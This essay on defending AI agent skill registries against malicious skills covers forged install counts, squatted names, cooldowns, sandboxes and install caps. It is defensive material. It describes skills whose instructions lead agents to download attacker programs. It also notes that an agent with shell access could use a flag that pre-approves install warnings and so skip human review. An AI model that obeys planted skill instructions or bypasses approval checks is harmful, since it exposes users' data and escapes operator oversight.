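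A clean scan can also make a forged install count more convincing. A visitor who saw that a TrojanPony skill had passed three scans and had a high install count would have had two reasons to trust it.

Hiding every flagged skill wouldn't solve the problem, because scanners flag popular skills about as often as others. On skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installs had been flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19% of all skills. A registry that hid every flagged skill would lose about one in six popular skills, and a malicious copy might become the top result once the original was hidden.

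A registry could instead use popularity to decide which listings people review first. The top 1% of ClawHub's listings, about 650 skills, receive 21% of all downloads. A team spending ten minutes on each skill could read them all in about 110 hours, including those that no scanner had flagged. This would take far less time than checking 5,000 flags from across the registry and would protect many more users per hour of work.

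The review would have to happen before the skill ranked highly, because Silverfort's forged downloads put its skill first in its category within minutes. ClawHub could keep a skill out of the top results until a person had reviewed its current version. A reviewer would then see an attacker's skill before forged downloads could bring it to many users. Honest skills that became popular quickly would also have to wait. Popular skills would have to wait after each update too, unless the registry kept recommending the last version a reviewer had approved.

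## What should be checked before an agent installs a skill?

Even a registry that reviews its most popular skills will sometimes rank a malicious one near the top. Checks that don't depend on rank can still limit the harm. They cover who published the skill, which version the agent will get, how long that version has been public, and what it can access once it runs. Tools for software packages offer most of these checks and tools for skills offer some, though many are off by default.

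### Agents that install for themselves

A person choosing a skill may ask a colleague, put off the decision or notice an odd name, whereas an agent can search and install within seconds. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw refuses releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious, but if the verdict is Review, it prints a link to the audit and continues installing. A person might follow the link, but an agent probably won't unless told to. A search without a query returns the trending list, so an agent that browses this way starts with a list based on popularity alone.

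Agents also tend to make the same mistake. A thousand people comparing five listings will probably choose different skills, but a thousand agents that take the top result will all install the same one, so one forged count can mislead them all. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's advice on what to review before installing includes downloads and stars. An agent that follows this advice may be misled by the forged count again.

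Software developers have had a milder version of this problem with Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, cite earlier findings that 56.2% of Dependabot's update schedules were daily and that other automation accepted about 8% of its proposals. Those projects at least had a list of packages that people had chosen, which an agent looking for a new skill often lacks.

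### Who published it?

The official MCP Registry ties each name to something the publisher controls. To use a name that begins with "io.github" and a username, a publisher must log in to GitHub as that user or run a GitHub workflow in that user's repositories, according to the registry's README on pkg.go.dev. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher must prove control of the domain, for example by putting a key file on the website, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries and downstream marketplaces.

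ClawHub learned in June 2026 that 23 plugins under the prefixes @openclaw and @clawhub belonged to unrelated accounts. The firm Manifold Security found them, Underhill reported. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub hadn't reserved those prefixes for every package it already listed. Some of the plugins could make payments or run Git commands on the user's machine, according to HEAL Security, and ClawHub unlisted all 23 within two days of hearing about them. An official-looking name is a risk even if the code is harmless, because the plugin's owner can change the code later.

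According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now rejects a plugin if its prefix doesn't match the publishing account. ClawHub also refuses topic labels such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" on skills. When two parties dispute a name, staff weigh public evidence, such as control of a matching web domain or npm prefix.

These checks stop an attacker from using somebody else's exact name, but not a similar one. The attacker behind the malicious Paperclip skills owned the name getpaperclipai, so a GitHub login would have confirmed their ownership. An agent therefore needs to know the right name beforehand, for instance from a link on the product's website.

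A skill published from a stolen account also passes every check on names. OpenClaw increases this risk somewhat by letting releases from official ClawHub publishers skip its trust check at installation. Someone who stole one of those accounts would still have to get past ClawHub's pre-publication checks.

### Where the files came from

Provenance is a signed record of a release's source and build process. If a thief uploads a malicious version with a stolen publishing token, that version will lack the usual record, so checking provenance can expose it. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, can be set to refuse a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version of the same package.

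Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17, all in packages that had published evidence before. Attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence with the access they already had. The rule also can't help when attackers control the project's normal build process, as they did in the first ChainDrop releases.

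The rule also blocked legitimate software, including 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. Fourteen of those 16 failed to install because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Of 4,516 public repositories that had turned the rule on, 37.1% had made exceptions.

For skills, provenance is more useful as a guide for a reviewer than as an automatic test. OpenClaw's verification command can link to the exact commit (a saved state of a repository) that a release came from, but only if ClawHub has traced the source itself, not if the publisher has merely declared it. The reviewer can then read the right files, but still has to judge whether they are safe.

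### Keeping the version that somebody checked

Pinning prevents a skill from changing after that review. GitHub's command-line tool can pin a skill to a release tag or a commit, and it skips pinned skills during updates, according to GitHub (2026). A commit is safer because a repository's owner can move a tag to different files. OpenClaw can install an exact version from ClawHub. It can also install skills listed on skills.sh. ClawHub supplies the exact GitHub commit for these skills and labels them as not scanned by ClawHub.

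Pinning a skill keeps its files as they are at that moment. Anyone who had pinned a Paperclip copy between 5 and 10 July would have kept the clean files, but anyone who had pinned one on 12 July would have kept the malicious ones. People who pin skills also stop receiving security fixes until they choose to update.

A pin covers only the skill's own files, not a web page like the one AIR changed. A skill can also tell the agent to download and run the latest version of another program. OpenClaw's published rules for ClawHub forbid this unless people can clearly review what will run. A reviewer should therefore look for anything a skill fetches, and either pin that too or save a copy.

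### Waiting before accepting a new version

Package tools increasingly ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time, which gives people time to find any malware before the tools install it. The table draws on pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* and Willison (2026).

| Tool | Waiting period |
| --- | --- |
| pnpm | One day by default |
| Dependabot | Three days by default since July 2026 |
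| npm | Optional since February 2026 |
| pip, the standard Python installer | Optional since January 2026 |

Tanaka and colleagues found that before Dependabot had a default delay, 64.3% of the general delays set in popular GitHub projects were seven days.

The evidence for waiting before installing a new release is better than that for provenance rules. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. pnpm's default is less strict, because it accepts a newer version when no older one fits the request. Users get a strict wait if they set the period themselves.

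These results may not carry over to skills. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks, so a seven-day wait would have protected people for only the first week. When a registry lists skills directly from GitHub, an installer also can't rely on the commit date to tell how old a change is, because authors can set that date to anything they like. The registry would have to record when it first detected each change.

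*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting to install a new version works only because other people install it first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, nobody would be there to notice the attack. The objection holds for attacks that only become visible in use, because a universal delay would postpone their discovery by the same amount. But security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims, so a delay would still give them time to look for other attacks.

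The essay proposes that registries instead hold every new release in a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it. The project's maintainers would get a notice that a release was coming, so someone whose account had been stolen might learn of the theft before any user got the malware. Debian already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing distribution.

npm and ClawHub have adopted a much shorter version of this. npm scans new releases before anyone can install them, which causes what GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) calls a short delay. ClawHub keeps a new release out of search and installation until automated checks pass. Its publishing workflow waits 30 minutes by default, so the checks evidently take minutes rather than days. That leaves little time for a person to look. Users can also bypass the hold for some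 skills hosted on GitHub by adding an option to the install command.

When a new version fixes a security flaw, waiting to install it gives attackers more time to use the flaw, as Willison points out. A sensible rule would let a person approve an urgent fix early, after checking that the warning about the flaw came from a source other than the new release.

### Approved lists

An organisation can avoid most of the ranking problem by letting agents install only skills it has approved. Forged downloads then have no direct effect, because the agent never chooses from the public results. The security firm Trail of Bits, which publishes its own curated collection, recommends this approach in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) and strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings. Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available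 to their staff.

OpenClaw's configuration can limit which installed skills each agent sees, so that an agent for searching documents has one skill and another agent has none. By default there is no limit. OpenClaw's *Skills config* describes another control, an install policy. Before each installation or update, OpenClaw runs a program chosen by the operator, which returns "allow", "warn" or "block". The program could check the skill against a list of approved publishers, versions and hashes.

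The policy is off by default, but once someone turns it on, OpenClaw blocks the installation if the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026) describes a flaw that could cause some versions of OpenClaw to skip the policy for plugins. The developers fixed it in version 2026.6.9. OpenClaw also lets agents write their own skills by default, and the documented list of installations that the policy covers doesn't mention these skills.

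Users of a curated list trust the curator instead of the crowd, and curators make mistakes, as the maintainers who accepted AIR's test skill did. A company has an advantage over a public collection because its list can be short and its reviewers know what their colleagues need the skills for. Reading 50 skills at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours, though the reviewers would have to repeat some of that work for every update they accept.

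A company has little reason to review an unknown publisher's skill when its approved list already includes an adequate one, which puts new publishers at a disadvantage. That may be acceptable for a bank, but a public registry that followed the same rule would end up recommending the same few publishers to everybody. Slow approval can also push employees to install skills on their own, so a company that wants them to follow its list needs somebody who answers requests quickly.

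### Asking a person

A person who approves installations can catch mistakes that a fixed rule doesn't anticipate, such as an agent installing a skill that nobody needs. When OpenClaw's install policy returns "warn", a person at the keyboard has to type the skill's name to continue, and the policy then checks the files again. The warning can't be approved automatically. If it is too long to display in full, OpenClaw blocks the installation so that nobody approves text they can only partly see.

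A direct command can bypass this by including an option that approves every warning in advance. The option is meant for use after a review, but an agent with permission to run any shell command could presumably use it without one. The operator would have to prevent this by restricting which commands the agent can run.

Frequent prompts tire people, who then approve without reading. ClawHub had rated about 38% of the skills that Koc and colleagues studied as suspicious. If OpenClaw asked for approval before installing any skill with that rating, and people chose skills at random, more than a third of installations would bring a prompt, mostly for honest skills. Tanaka and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem with an older update tool, where many notifications took people's attention for no corresponding benefit.

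People respond to repeated false alarms from pnpm's rule by adding exceptions. Most exceptions named one exact version, which is reasonable after a review, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages. Someone who had exempted all of axios to install a legitimate release would also have let in the attacker's later release.

Prompts are more likely to work if they are rare and contain a question a person can answer. "Install this skill?" is hard to judge, but "This publisher is new to your company, and the skill wants to read your email. Continue?" gives the person a reason to stop. Routine installations from an approved list need no prompt.

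### What the skill can reach

All of these checks can fail, so it matters what a malicious skill can do once it runs. A sandbox restricts which files and websites a program can use, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in one. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can write to only two folders and contact only listed hosts. If it tries to reach another host, NemoClaw blocks the attempt and asks the operator.

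Limiting an agent to a list of permitted hosts would probably have stopped the malicious Paperclip setup guide, which told agents to download a program from the attacker's own server. It would do less against an attacker who uses a permitted service. The default list in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) includes GitHub, npm and Telegram. An attacker could put malware in a GitHub repository, or have stolen data sent to a Telegram account. Removing the hosts that an agent doesn't need would block attacks through them.

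OpenClaw has sandbox settings, including one that makes the agent's working folder read-only. A separate policy tool can report whether an agent's settings meet a rule, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, it doesn't enforce anything while the agent runs. The operator has to turn on the sandbox.

npm has narrowed permissions at installation too. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that packages would no longer run their own scripts during installation unless the project allowed it. pnpm has the same default. Neither measure would be enough for skills, because a skill can do harm through its written instructions, which the agent reads later.

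The hardest cases are skills that need dangerous permissions to work. An email skill has to read and send mail, so no sandbox can stop it from forwarding a private message to the wrong person without also breaking the skill. The operator can limit the skill to one mailbox, or let it write drafts that a person sends.

### Limiting a new skill's exposure

Registries could also limit how many people a new skill reaches until a reviewer has read it. Silverfort's test skill ran about 3,900 times in six days, or about 650 times a day. A cap of 50 runs a day would have cut the total to 300, a 92% reduction.

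However, Silverfort counted runs, and a registry can limit only installations. If each user ran Silverfort's skill ten times, the 3,900 runs came from 390 installations, or 65 a day. A cap of 50 a day would then have reduced installations by 23%, and preventing 92% of the harm would have required a cap of about five a day.

A cap of 50 would hardly affect most honest publishers. The median ClawHub listing had 515 downloads in June, when most listings were about two to three and a half months old, so a typical skill averaged fewer than ten downloads a day. The skills that reached the cap would be most worth reviewing.

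An attacker who forged downloads of their own skill would use up its download allowance, but a competitor could use up an honest newcomer's allowance in the same way. To prevent this, the registry would have to count only installations by logged-in users, or limit how often the skill appears in search results instead.

The cap also has to apply to publishers, not just listings. By February, twelve accounts had published 1,184 malicious skills. A limit of 50 installations a day per listing would have allowed those skills up to 59,200 a day in total, while the same limit per publisher would have allowed only 600. Attackers would respond by opening more accounts, each of which would add up to 50 installations a day for $0.26, the US price of a phone check.

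A registry could make extra accounts less useful by reserving the last of its five search results for unreviewed skills and rotating which one appears there. Every new account would then compete for the same place. An attacker with 29 of the 30 unreviewed skills in a category would still get most of the turns, so the registry would also need to group near-copies. Honest newcomers would get some exposure, though less than they might get today.

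Updates need a cap too, with most users staying on the reviewed version while a limited number receive the new one.

No major skill registry seems to have such a cap. The closest measure is the moderation hold described in OpenClaw's documentation, but it follows a severe finding or policy issue, so it wouldn't apply to a new account with no record.

### Installing a calendar skill

Suppose Ana asks her agent to find a skill for Datebook, a fictional calendar service. The genuine skill, datebook/calendar, has 900 downloads. Mal published a copy two days ago as getdatebook/calendar and forged 20,000 downloads for it. Ana's company and the registry use the checks described above.

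1. **Search.** Mal's copy would have come first on downloads, but the registry hasn't reviewed it and so shows it fifth. The genuine skill is second.
2. **Approved list.** Neither skill is on the company's list, so the agent can't install one by itself. It sends a request to Ben, who looks after the list.
3. **Publisher.** Datebook's website links to the publisher name "datebook". Ben rejects Mal's copy without having to find the malware in it.
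4. **Waiting period.** The newest genuine version, 2.4, is six hours old. The company waits seven days, so Ben looks at version 2.3, which came out five weeks ago. If somebody stole Datebook's account this morning, Ana won't get what they published.
5. **Audit and source.** The registry rates version 2.3 Review because it can change appointments, which Ben expected. He follows the link to the exact commit and reads the files. One of them tells the agent to fetch a setup guide from Datebook's website, so Ben reads the guide and saves a copy with the skill.
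6. **Approval and pinning.** Ben adds this copy to the approved list along with its hash. The agent installs it, and the next employee who needs it won't have to ask.
7. **Permissions.** The skill runs in a sandbox that can reach Datebook and the company's model provider. It has access to Ana's calendar, but not to her email or saved passwords.

The whole process might take Ben 20 minutes, mostly for reading. If he missed something harmful in version 2.3, the skill still couldn't steal Ana's passwords or contact an unknown server. But it could add a stranger to her meetings, and Datebook would send that person the details. If Ana only wants her agent to look up appointments, Ben can prevent this by giving the skill read-only access to her calendar.
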